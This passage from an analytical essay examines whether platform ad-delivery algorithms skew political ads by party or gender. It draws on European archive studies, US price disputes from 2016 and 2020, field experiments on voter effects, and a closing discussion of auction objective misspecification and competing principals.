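| Populist parties | Non-populist parties | +6.2 points | About +3.1 points |
| Far-right parties | Centrist parties | +7.0 points | About +3.5 points |
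| Far-left parties | Centrist parties | −7.4 points | About −3.7 points |

The abstract's 6-point "male share" is really the excess share, in the third column.

Populist parties' ads had a more male audience than other parties' ads in 16 of the 22 countries where they ran. The excess male share of populist ads was highest in Germany (21.3 percentage points), Sweden (19.8) and Finland (12.7). Populist ads reached more women than men in Estonia (by 9.9 points), Cyprus (1.9) and Slovakia (1.7). In Sweden, the audience was 71% male for far-right parties' ads and 56% female for far-left parties' ads.

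The main estimate of 6.2 points is less precise than the paper's 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 6.6 points suggests. One party's ads tend to resemble each other, so 110,000 ads contain much less information than 110,000 independent observations would. Bär and colleagues say they allowed for this, but an appendix repeats the estimate with an interval of 2.7 to 9.7 points. The wider interval is safer to quote, although the appendix presents it as a result for men's share of viewers. That label is probably a mistake, because switching to that measure should halve the estimate, as it did for the far right and far left.

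The estimate held up in other checks. It was 5.8 points in the last month of the campaign and 4.6 when the researchers matched populist ads with similar ads from other parties. The choice of controls moved it more:

| Controls added to the basic model | Estimate for populist parties |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 points |
| Images and video | 5.5 points |
| Age targeting | 8.5 points |
| Both | 6.2 points |

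The gap is therefore very probably real. But all these checks use the same archive, so none of them can rule out a cause that the archive doesn't record.

The study also found that populist parties accounted for 25% of the spending but 21% of the impressions, which is about a fifth fewer impressions per euro than other parties. This is some evidence against the idea that populists always get cheaper ads, though ad prices differ so much between countries that the gap may only reflect where populists advertised.

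### How hidden targeting could produce the same result

For the European study, the researchers could obtain only the age and gender settings. They had no data on interests, behaviors or job titles.

Suppose Meta's delivery is neutral, so each ad reaches a fair sample of the people it targets. Non-populist parties target everyone, and 53% of their viewers are men. Populist parties target everyone with 80% of their ads, but aim the other 20% at people interested in hunting, of whom 68.5% are men.

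| Ads | Gender setting in the archive | Men | Women | Excess male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-populist, all | All genders | 53% | 47% | 6 points |
| Populist, broad (80%) | All genders | 53% | 47% | 6 points |
| Populist, hunters (20%) | All genders | 68.5% | 31.5% | 37 points |
| Populist, average | All genders | 56.1% | 43.9% | 12.2 points |

The difference between the averages is 12.2 − 6 = 6.2 points, exactly the study's estimate, yet none of it comes from the algorithm. A regression can't remove the effect, because the hunting ads look the same as the others in the data. Hidden targeting could also mask a real skew, for instance if a populist party used lists of women to balance its audience.

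The study's other controls also leave gaps. Its only control for an ad's text is whether the tone is positive, neutral or negative. A positive ad about childcare and a positive ad about farming are therefore treated as the same, although they may appeal to different people. If Meta shows farming ads mostly to men regardless of which party places them, delivery is skewed by topic, not by party.

Smaller budgets could also explain some of the populist gap. The regression doesn't control for spending, and the study's totals imply that populist parties spent about €150 per ad and others about €240. In their job-ad research, Ali and colleagues found that ads with the smallest budgets reached the most heavily male audiences.

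Bär and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish that the algorithm caused the gap, and Capozzi acknowledges the same problem. In Capozzi's Swiss results, a statistical model given only the age and gender of an ad's viewers could distinguish the Swiss People's Party's ads from other parties' fairly well. It ranked a random ad from that party above a random ad from another party 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The archive data are consistent with both microtargeting by parties, which is how Capozzi interprets this result, and algorithmic bias, which Bär and colleagues consider a likely explanation for similar patterns.

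### The dispute over prices in 2016

Campaigns also want different things from their ads, and this was central to a dispute about the 2016 US presidential election. The dispute began in February 2018, when Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, wrote an article about the election in Wired. He argued that Facebook's auction favored Donald Trump's ads because they were provocative and drew more reactions than Hillary Clinton's, and that Clinton was paying "Manhattan prices" while Trump paid "Detroit prices".

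Vanian (2018) reports in *Facebook Says Donald Trump Paid More for Online Ads Than Hillary Clinton* that Trump's digital director, Brad Parscale, bet that the campaign's advantage had been "100x to 200x", with some CPMs of pennies. Clinton responded that platforms' role in democracy needed fixing before the midterms.

Facebook replied with a chart of the two campaigns' daily CPMs. Andrew Bosworth, who had run Facebook's ad business during the campaign, wrote in *CPM Comparison* that Trump had paid slightly more on most days of the general election. He added that prices depend on audience size and objective, and that the campaigns had different strategies.

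The chart is good evidence against a 100-fold advantage in average CPM, but it doesn't settle whether Facebook favored either side, because it doesn't show what the campaigns would have paid for the same ad buy. The Benton Institute's *What Facebook Isn't Saying About Trump's and Clinton's Campaign Ads* raises this objection. According to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained and Political Wire (2018) quoted, 84% of Trump's budget went to ads meant to get people to do something, such as donate, compared with 56% of Clinton's.

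That difference makes CPMs a poor guide to who got the better deal. Suppose Trump paid $12 per 1,000 impressions and got two donations, while Clinton paid $10 and got one. Trump's CPM was higher, but he paid $6 per donation while Clinton paid $10.

The chart also left out the free impressions a campaign gets when users share its ads. If 1,000 paid impressions cost $10 and lead to 500 free ones, the average price is $6.67 per 1,000. Facebook declined to tell BuzzFeed News how far the candidates' ads had spread through sharing.

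In tweets reproduced in Axios' *Hillary Clinton v. Facebook* (2018), Bosworth also argued that an auction sets the price of each impression, "so by definition this pricing cannot be discriminatory". This doesn't follow, because Facebook's predictions help decide who wins the auction and at what price. Two campaigns can bid the same amount for the same person and get different results.

Bosworth conceded that the auction favors good ads, but estimated the effect at around 10% in either direction. The following year, Ali and colleagues found a 40% difference in first-day CPM between a Sanders ad and a Trump ad targeted at the same conservative audience. The estimates may differ because Bosworth was counting only the quality score, not the estimated action rate.

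### Biden's and Trump's prices in 2020

By 2020, outsiders could use Facebook's archive to compare ad prices. The Markup's *Facebook Charged Biden a Higher Price Than Trump for Campaign Ads* (2020) did so for every known ad that the two presidential campaigns bought between July 1 and October 13.

| Estimated CPM | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All ads, whole period | $25.52 | $23.09 |
| Swing states, July and August | $34.34 | $16.55 |
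| Elsewhere, July and August | $28.55 | $20.35 |
| Swing states, September 1 to October 13 | $25.19 | $28.21 |

Over the whole period, Biden paid about 11% more per impression, which cost the campaign an extra $8 million.

In an accompanying methods article, The Markup (2020) explains that the reporters used the midpoints of Facebook's ranges. They counted an ad as a swing-state ad if at least 60% of its spending went to those states, which have about 40% of the US population. They excluded ads whose price they couldn't estimate, which were those that cost under $100 or had fewer than 1,000 or more than a million impressions. This was a sensible way to avoid the problem with small ads, but it left only 43% of Biden's ads and 21% of Trump's in the comparison. Readers can therefore conclude little from it about the cheap ads that made up most of Trump's campaign.

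As a check, the reporters went back to the ads with over a million impressions, whose cost they knew fairly well. In July and August, Biden's ads in this group cost $54,000 on average and Trump's about $23,000. After that, Biden's averaged about $32,000 and Trump's about $39,000. This matches the main result, although ads in this group could have had very different numbers of impressions.

If Facebook's system had a fixed tilt toward Trump, the advantage should have lasted into September. A change in the campaigns' audiences, objectives or ads would more easily explain when the reversal happened. Relevance predictions could still have affected the price, since they also depend on the ads and audiences.

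Audience alone seems able to change prices a lot. Facebook showed a Biden health care ad to people in Minnesota for an estimated $2.30 per 1,000 impressions. A week later, an identical ad cost $129 in Florida. Rounding errors are likely to be largest at extreme prices, so the real ratio may have been well below 56 to 1. Still, given differences this large, an 11% gap between two campaigns with different audiences is weak evidence of favoritism.

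Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told The Markup that the article misunderstood digital advertising and that "all ads, from all advertisers, compete fairly in the same auction". He attributed price differences to the advertiser's choices, such as targeting and bid strategy, and did not mention relevance. He did not dispute any of the findings, nor did he answer when the reporters asked whether Facebook had checked its relevance algorithms for political bias. The reporters said they could not determine why the prices differed.

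### India, Google and TikTok

A similar price gap appeared in India, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Reporters' Collective, a group of journalists, compared what Facebook charged for ads for the ruling BJP and for the opposition Congress party. Quartz reported that over 22 months, the BJP, its candidates and affiliated organizations paid an average of 41,844 rupees per million views, while Congress paid 53,776, or 29% more. When the journalists added other advertisers who promoted the BJP, the gap rose to 32%.

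The journalists attribute the lower price to polarizing content that keeps users engaged. They may be right, but they compared averages, so the difference could also arise because the parties targeted different regions or age groups. Meta said that it applies its policies "uniformly without regard to anyone's political positions".

There are fewer archive studies of delivery on other platforms, partly because the data are more limited. In 2020, the US presidential candidates bought $158 million of ads from Google, but The Markup's reporters couldn't calculate CPMs because Google's public reports weren't detailed enough. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, 2022) covers Facebook, Google and TikTok using only what the platforms publish, and describes the algorithms that price and distribute ads as complex and opaque. TikTok bans paid political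 ads, so an archive of its ads can at most show those that got past the ban.

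## Estimating the effect on voters

A measured skew shows who saw an ad, but not whether anyone voted differently because of it. To estimate that, an auditor has to weigh two groups against each other:

> Change in margin = votes lost among people who missed the ad − votes gained among people who saw it in their place

An audit can estimate how many people are in each group. Estimating how much the ad would have changed their behavior requires experiments on voters, and this second estimate is less reliable.

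### What the ad was meant to do

Showing an ad to supporters mostly wastes money if the ad is meant to win over opponents or undecided voters. But supporters are the right audience for an ad that asks people to vote or donate, so skewing delivery toward them can help a campaign. Voters also have an interest in learning what the other candidates propose, and skewed delivery can make that harder even when it suits every campaign.

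Many political ads aren't meant to persuade. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) examined the ads that Facebook users saw in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Of the presidential ad impressions, 46% were for ads that asked for donations, 26% for ads meant to persuade and 17% for ads that collected users' information. People mostly saw donation ads from their own party, while the ads they saw from the other party were mostly meant to persuade.

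Campaigns also chose much of this one-sided audience themselves. Depending on the definition of a presidential ad, 73% or 90% of impressions came from ads that used the advertiser's own data, such as lists of supporters. An auditor who attributes all of the imbalance to the delivery algorithm will overstate the number of people who missed an ad because of skew.

### Removing political ads in 2020

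The same study includes the best experiment on political ads as a whole. From September 24 to November 3, 2020, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with the next ads in line. For a second Facebook group, it removed only the ads that used advertisers' data. Including the control groups, the study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

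Allcott and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations or views of the candidates, after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. The table compares Facebook users who saw political ads with those who didn't. A "net vote" is a change of one vote in the margin, so a person who switches sides counts as two.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of seeing the ads | 95% interval |
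|---|---|---|
| Net votes for own party's candidate, per 100 people | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| Turnout in official records | −0.9 points | −3.2 to +1.3 points |
| Recorded donations per person | +$0.96 | −$1.16 to +$3.07 |

The paper labels its turnout figures as percentage points, but they are evidently proportions. For instance, it says the results rule out effects above "0.0069 percentage points", although the researchers designed the Facebook study to detect an effect of 1.5 points. The correct limit is probably 0.69 points.

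The intervals include effects large enough to matter to a campaign. They rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, but an earlier study cited in the paper estimated that television ads gained about six votes for the same amount. Facebook ads could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television ads and still be consistent with the experiment's results.

The volunteers were also unusual. About 0.5% of the 14.6 million Facebook users Meta invited completed the first survey. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users, but weighting can't correct for every difference. Ads may also work better earlier in a campaign or in a less polarized race.

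### Why this test doesn't measure skew

The experiment compared seeing all political ads with seeing none, whereas skew changes the share of ads a voter sees from each party. Suppose a voter would see 30 ads from each of two parties under even delivery, and each ad moves the voter equally far toward its sponsor. Removing all 60 ads would not change the voter's preference, however persuasive the ads were, because their effects cancel out. But if skewed delivery replaced ten of one party's ads with ten of the other's, the voter would see 20 ads from the first party and 40 from the second, and would move toward the second.

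Under the study's broader definition, 92% of the partisan presidential ads that Democrats saw favored their own side, as did 66% of those that Republicans saw. So the experiment mainly measured the effect of losing ads from one's own party, especially for Democrats. It provides much less information about the effect of losing the other party's ads, which are the ones that skew mainly withholds.

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't directly identify the return on one party's ads. To estimate it, they assume that ads from a person's own party and from the opposing party have equal and opposite effects.

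A direct test would randomly assign users to receive political ads through either ordinary delivery or delivery that ignores predicted relevance. The campaigns, targeting and budgets would stay the same, and researchers would compare the two groups' voting records. Only the platform could run such a test, and no one appears to have published one.

### Turnout

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger amount of advertising from one side. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. The analysis compared 1,711,547 voters in the target group with 287,735 from whom Acronym withheld its ads. The people the platform could identify saw an average of 754 ads each, which addresses a common complaint that small experiments show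 people too few ads to reveal an effect.

The campaign's estimated effect on average turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a model rated as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The 0.7-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but neither change was estimated precisely, and the researchers added this comparison to their plan after seeing early-voting data. Facebook matched only about 60% of the target group to accounts, so the effects on people who saw the ads were probably larger.

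Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results. When they used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding differences between groups, they got larger and statistically significant average effects. They attribute the difference to the method and don't dispute the original findings. Because Acronym's groups were assigned at random, the simpler comparison is safer to use in a calculation.

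These estimates suggest that skew may do a campaign very little harm. If Acronym's ads reached 100,000 Biden leaners, about 400 more of them would vote. If the ads reached 100,000 Trump leaners instead, about 300 fewer of them would vote. The benefit to Biden would be similar in both cases, though some leaners would vote for the other candidate.

The effect of skew would be hard to detect even in an experiment this large. With a standard error of 0.12 points, the experiment could reliably detect only average changes in turnout of about 0.34 points or more. Skew affects only part of people's exposure, so its effect is probably smaller.

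Ads that encourage people to register to vote have also had disappointing results. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomized trials among groups with low registration. The ads reached many people, but none of the trials found an effect on registration.

### Persuasion

Survey experiments find larger effects because they show people an ad and ask about their vote immediately afterward. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 146 such experiments, covering 617 ads from Democratic and other left-leaning groups and over 500,000 respondents. The average ad shifted vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2018. The researchers expect much smaller effects in real campaigns, where people can scroll past an ad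 and have time to forget it.

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people and found small effects whatever the viewer's party. The people whom skew excludes may therefore be about as persuadable as those it favors, with ads having only a small effect on either group. This weakens the argument that skew does little harm because a campaign's opponents can't be persuaded.

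Field experiments have found smaller effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned areas of Florida to receive Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2018 and found little effect on vote share. An analysis they cite of 49 earlier field experiments estimated that the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections is close to zero.

### A larger estimate from Germany

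In *The role of social media ads for election outcomes*, Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2025) compared the votes for 1,785 candidates in Germany's 2021 election with the impressions that each candidate's ads received on Facebook and Instagram. An extra 200,000 impressions was associated with 2.1% more votes, or about 500 votes, at an ad cost of €4 per vote. In 12 of the 299 constituencies, 500 more votes would have put the runner-up in first place.

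This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody assigned the ads at random. Candidates who advertise more may also be better campaigners. The researchers controlled for party, constituency, past results, incumbency, budget and effort. They also calculated that a hidden factor three times as strong as incumbency couldn't explain away the result, though a stronger factor could still exist.

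The ad auction favors ads that people respond to, so candidates may get more impressions because they are already popular. The study found a similar association with spending, which partly answers this objection, but parties may also spend more on candidates who are doing well. The margin of error is probably also too small, because the calculation groups candidates by party and there are only six parties.

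The same problem affects a study of ads that discouraged voting in 2016. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, recorded the ads volunteers saw and checked whether those volunteers voted. According to Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, turnout was about 2% lower among people who saw such ads than among similar people who didn't. Algorithms choose who sees an ad partly by past behavior, which may also predict whether a person votes. This may weaken Petrova's argument that ads avoid the problem of self-selection because algorithms choose who sees them.

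### How many votes are at stake

If skew keeps an ad from 200,000 voters, and the ad would have persuaded 0.2% of them to vote for the candidate, the candidate loses 200,000 × 0.002 = 400 votes. The candidate's margin falls by 400 if those people stay home instead, and by 800 if they vote for the rival.

We can replace the 0.2% with an estimate based on evidence by assuming that each of the 200,000 people would have seen the ad five times, or 1 million impressions in total. Allcott and colleagues converted their own results and those of five other experiments into net votes per 1,000 impressions. The table scales these figures up to 1 million impressions and adds the association found in Germany, assuming that each extra vote in the German data adds one vote to the margin.

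| Evidence | Net votes per million impressions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential race, 2020, broad definition of presidential ads | 350 | −40 to 750 |
| Same experiment, narrow definition | 930 | −50 to 1,910 |
| US state legislative race, 2012 | 890 | −640 to 2,410 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 920 | −370 to 2,200 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 700 | −1,810 to 3,220 |
| Florida congressional race, 2018 | −380 | −16,000 to 15,200 |
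| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23,100 | −4,800 to 50,900 |
| German association, 2021 | 2,500 | 1,300 to 3,600 |

Every experimental interval includes zero. The most precise one runs from a loss of 40 votes to a gain of 750, so 400 votes and zero are both plausible. The immediate effect of 0.8 points in the presidential survey tests would give 1,600 votes, which is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. All these figures assume that the people who missed the ad would respond like the people in the studies.

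In a local race, far fewer people can miss the ad. A German constituency has about 200,000 eligible voters. If half of them are non-aligned and skew keeps the ad from a fifth of that half, 20,000 people miss it, and an effect of 0.2% puts 40 votes at stake. But the effect per person may be larger in a quiet race. VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* covers 240 experiments with mail, canvassing, calls and texts, and finds that effects on turnout are 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections. If ads follow the same pattern and the 0.2% comes from a presidential race, the 40 votes become roughly 60 to 170, enough to decide a few very close contests.

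Margins are usually much larger in national elections. Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin in 2016 by just under 23,000 votes, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The original 400 votes would be less than 2% of that margin. An ad that turned 0.2% of the people it reached into new voters would have to reach over 11 million more people, about twice the state's population, to change the result.

Skew also affects the rival's ads. If one candidate loses 40 votes because of it and the other loses 35, the margin changes by only five. An auditor who counts only one side's losses will exaggerate the effect on the result.

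### Unequal access

These numbers are a good reason to doubt that skew decides many elections, but it could still be unfair. Two candidates with equal budgets may reasonably expect equal access to the same voters, just as they would expect equal time in a debate that changes few minds.

At the first-day prices in Ali and colleagues' week-long test, $10,000 would have bought about 910,000 impressions among conservatives for the Trump ad and 650,000 for the Sanders ad. By the most precise estimate in the table, that difference of 260,000 impressions amounts to about 90 votes. Even if it changed no votes, the Sanders campaign could object to paying more to reach the same audience.

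A platform could reply that campaigns have always paid more to reach an uninterested audience. That defense is reasonable when viewers actually dislike an ad, but weaker when the ads look identical and only the linked page differs, as in Ali and colleagues' other test.

Higher prices also hurt poorer campaigns most, because richer ones can pay extra and still reach the other side's voters. Hewitt and colleagues find a similar advantage in ad testing, which mainly benefits campaigns that can afford to show their best ads widely.

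### Filter bubbles and backfire

The filter-bubble claim is that personalized systems surround people with views they already hold and so make them more extreme. Skewed delivery only partly fits the first half of this claim, because about a third of the partisan presidential ads that Republicans saw on Facebook in 2020 were pro-Democratic, under the broader definition.

Evidence for the second half is weaker. Removing political ads didn't measurably change polarization, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations. An effect of that size would still equal about two years of the long-term rise in Americans' hostility toward the other party. "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing" is another study from the same project, listed in Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

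Results differ across platforms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed did shift people's political opinions. This is a reason to be careful about generalizing from Meta, but it isn't evidence about ads, because the experiment changed the whole feed.

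More exposure to opponents might also backfire. In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats showed no significant change. But Aggarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, after which they gave less conservative answers on some questions.

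In the survey tests, ads had small positive effects on average, so backfire is probably not the usual response, though it remains possible for particular ads and audiences. In those cases the number of votes at stake is negative, and the campaign loses fewer votes when skew keeps the ad from that audience.

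## Deciding whether the optimizer has the wrong objective

An audit may find a political skew, trace it to the platform's relevance predictions and estimate how many votes it could affect. The auditor still has to decide whether anything is wrong with the delivery system. A platform can fix bad predictions with better data, but if the system is optimizing for the wrong objective, better data will only make it do so more effectively.

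There are three possible diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | The system misjudges how users would respond to the ad | Replace the predictions with true response rates, and the skew shrinks or disappears |
| Wrong objective | The objective omits something worth more than it would cost to include | The skew remains with true response rates, and the omitted goal is worth its price |
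| Right objective, unwelcome result | Some people dislike the skew, but removing it would cost more than it is worth | The skew remains with true response rates, and the omitted goal is not worth its price |

AI safety researchers use the term "objective misspecification" when a system optimizes a stated goal that omits something its designers or the people affected care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes this problem from bad predictions. A wrong objective causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", while a system with the right objective but bad predictions would behave well if its beliefs were perfect.

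### Testing the predictions

In the earlier example, a campaign bid $2 per click. The predicted click rate was 1.0% among aligned users and 0.6% among non-aligned users, so the ad was worth $20 per 1,000 impressions in the first group and $12 in the second. It beat the rival ad, worth $15, only among aligned users.

The prediction error explains the skew only if the true click rate among non-aligned users is above 0.75%. If the true rate is 0.9%, for example, correcting the prediction removes the skew. If it is 0.7%, the prediction of 0.6% is still wrong, but correcting it raises the ad's value only to $14, and the ad still loses. If 0.6% is accurate, better predictions won't reduce the skew.

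Better predictions can even create a skew. Suppose a cruder model doesn't distinguish between the two groups and predicts 0.8% for everyone, which is the average if the groups are the same size. The ad is then worth $16 in both groups and wins the auctions for both. With perfect predictions, it wins only the auctions for the aligned group and no longer reaches the other half of its audience.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) makes a similar argument about social media in general. Platforms optimize for behavior they can predict, such as clicks, and treat it as a substitute for what people want or value. Lerman writes that the resulting mismatch "is not a prediction error" and that more accurate predictions may make it worse.

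A platform could test its predictions by showing the ad to a random sample of non-aligned users and counting the clicks. About 8,600 impressions would be enough to distinguish a true click rate of 0.9% from a predicted 0.6%, at the 1% significance level with 80% power. At $15 per 1,000 impressions, that would cost about $130. The platform could then rerun its recorded auctions with the measured rates. Outsiders can't do this because they can't see the predictions or the auctions.

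The closest outside evidence is the linked-page test by Ali and colleagues, who ran copies of an ad that users couldn't tell apart. Within any group of users, the copies should all have had the same true click rate, yet Facebook delivered them differently. If Facebook predicted that users would react differently to the copies, it was wrong. But the researchers had set up this error by giving Facebook's crawler pages that users never saw. In a real campaign, the linked page is a reasonable clue to who will like the ad, so the same kind of prediction could be accurate.

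### The price of political reach

Now assume the predictions are perfect. The auction is designed to maximize the total value of the ads it shows. Let v be the campaign ad's value per 1,000 impressions and r the value of its best rival. Showing the campaign ad instead of the rival adds v − r to the total, so the platform shows the campaign ad only when v is greater than r. Among non-aligned users, v − r is $12 − $15, a loss of $3 per 1,000 impressions.

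To add political reach to the objective, we can require the ad to get at least K thousand impressions among non-aligned users. Let N be the number of thousands it actually gets. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, λ (lambda), to the requirement and add it to the objective:

> Maximize: the sum of (v − r) over all impressions the ad gets, in thousands + λ × (N − K)

Each 1,000 non-aligned impressions now contributes v − r + λ. The rule for non-aligned users therefore becomes:

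> Show the ad if v + λ is greater than r

If v is $12 and r is $15, λ has to be $3. The two ads then tie, and the platform can break ties in the campaign's favor until N reaches K. The rule for aligned users doesn't change.

Adding $3 to an ad worth $12 is the same as multiplying its value by 1.25:

> Multiplier = 1 + λ ÷ v = 1 + 3 ÷ 12 = 1.25

The ad's value is its bid times its expected clicks, so the platform can get this result by multiplying the bid by 1.25 for non-aligned users. The $2 bid then counts as $2.50, the amount the campaign would have needed to bid to match the rival.

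Economists call λ a shadow price. Here it is the value the auction gives up by showing 1,000 non-aligned users the campaign ad instead of the rival ad. The multiplier expresses this price relative to the ad's own value. Without such a requirement, an auction effectively sets the price of political reach at zero.

The price rises with the amount of reach required. Suppose 90,000 non-aligned impressions are available, and the best rival is worth $13 for a third of them, $15 for another third and $18 for the rest.

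| Required non-aligned impressions | λ per 1,000 | Bid multiplier | Total value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $1 | 1.08 | $30 |
| 60,000 | $3 | 1.25 | $120 |
| 90,000 | $6 | 1.50 | $300 |

If reaching 1,000 more non-aligned users is worth $4 to the people the system should serve, an objective that leaves out political reach is wrong, and the platform should require 60,000 impressions but not 90,000. If it is worth only 50 cents, the original objective was right, even though the skew it produces is unwelcome.

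Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, prove a more general result for auctions with upper and lower limits on each group's share of an ad's audience. Under certain assumptions about the bids, the auction that earns the most within those limits converts each bid into a measure of expected revenue, then adds a constant that depends on the advertiser and the type of user. In their simulations with Yahoo bidding data, giving each advertiser equal coverage of different types of users cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue.

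Limits on audience shares also affect the group that already sees the ad. To make non-aligned users half of the audience in the example, the platform would add $3 to the ad's value among them and subtract $3 among aligned users, leaving it worth $17 among aligned users, which is still enough to win.

A single multiplier can't have the same effect as adding a constant to every ad's value. Multiplying by 1.25 adds $3 to an ad worth $12 but only $1 to an ad worth $4, so the least popular ads get the least help. Meta already uses a bid multiplier for US housing ads, as Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

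### The platform's case

The platform can argue that relevance benefits both users and advertisers, because users see ads that interest them and campaigns get more responses for their money. In the example, moving 1,000 impressions from aligned to non-aligned users would reduce the campaign's clicks by four.

Corpus and Koenecke, who designed a way to reduce skew, acknowledge these benefits and note that relevance scores also help filter out spam. They cite research by Joachim Baumann and colleagues implying that when groups engage with ads at different rates, equal delivery makes the system perform worse even if its predictions are perfectly accurate. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some groups much worse off.

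Burtch and colleagues argue that uneven audiences are informative for advertisers and that divergent delivery "is not a problem in itself". Many campaigns would probably agree, especially those seeking donations from their supporters.

This is a good argument when a campaign wants clicks or donations, but not when it wants to reach the other side. Ali and colleagues paid more to reach non-aligned users even when they chose the reach objective.

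The argument also depends on clicks showing what a user values. Lerman argues that clicks mostly record fast, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgments. Someone may click on ads that praise their own party but, on reflection, also want to know what the other party proposes. Lerman mainly discusses social media feeds, so the claim still needs to be tested on political ads.

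### The critics' case

Critics of the platform point out that a political ad can affect people other than the advertiser and the viewer, because voters who rarely hear from the other party still help choose everyone's government. Nobody bids on behalf of the public, so the auction's total value doesn't include this harm to others.

Ali and colleagues describe the possible effect of Facebook's delivery choices on political discourse as a negative externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on outsiders. They suspect that Facebook prioritizes user engagement or a user's value to the platform. Bär and colleagues describe a loss for parties, which can't reach a broad audience, and for voters, who don't see the full range of political views.

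This argument doesn't depend on any ad changing a vote. The problem might persist without anyone complaining, because voters don't notice ads they never see and a campaign that is getting cheap clicks has little reason to look for a skew.

Nobody knows what wider reach is worth, which weakens the critics' case. The 2020 experiment that removed political ads can't settle this, because it didn't test skew. Critics also need to say how much reach is enough. They could ask for an audience that matches the electorate, equal prices for both parties or a minimum number of non-aligned viewers. Each would lead to a different constraint and a different price.

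### The economists' case

An economist might argue that the rival ad's $15 value may reflect a real benefit to its advertiser and to users. That advertiser could be a shop, a charity or another candidate. High prices for a group may simply mean that many advertisers want its attention.

*Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) illustrates this with two groups of 50 people. An advertiser who bids 10 cents for everyone wins 25 people in one group and 40 in the other, because demand for the first group is higher. Bidding 40 cents for everyone wins 45 and 50. The gap comes from the auction, since the advertiser bids the same for both groups. The paper argues that advertisers who want a balanced audience should therefore judge their bidding by who sees the ad, not by whether they bid the same for each group.

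But competition can't explain a party gap between two ads that face the same rivals. In the $2 example, the whole difference comes from v, which depends on the platform's predictions.

*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) shows that two similar people can get completely different ads even if each advertiser values them almost equally, because each auction has only one winner. This follows from the objective, which is to maximize total value regardless of whether similar users are treated alike.

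*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarizes the first welfare theorem. Under this theorem, market results are efficient, meaning that nobody can be helped without hurting someone else, if markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade everything they value, including effects on third parties. An ad auction doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody can buy or sell a better-informed electorate in it. Even a perfect market would give more weight to people who start with more money, which is hard to defend in an election.

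### Whose objective counts

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system is aligned or misaligned only relative to a "principal", a person or group whose goals it is supposed to serve. Principals include those who build, use or profit from the system, and those it affects. A system can serve one principal well and another badly.

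| Principal | Plausible goal | Result in the $2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The highest total value | Achieved |
| Campaign that wants clicks | Cheap clicks | Achieved |
| Campaign that wants to persuade opponents | Reach among non-aligned users | Not achieved |
| User | Relevant ads, and perhaps some from the other side | Partly achieved |
| Electorate | Voters who hear from both sides | Not achieved |

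Stray, Vendrov and colleagues note in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) that users may also care about what other people see. A Democrat could be happy to see only Democratic ads but still want Republicans to see them, and clicks can't capture that preference.

Auditors cannot determine by measurement whose interests matter most, so a diagnosis should state whose interests it considers. Evidence can support or refute a claim such as "the objective is wrong for campaigns that want to reach both parties."

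The campaign has the simplest claim to set the optimizer's objective, because it paid for the ad and told the platform what it wanted. The electorate may have more at stake, but someone has to decide what the electorate's goal is. If the platform alone decided what political balance is right, it would gain even more power over campaigns.

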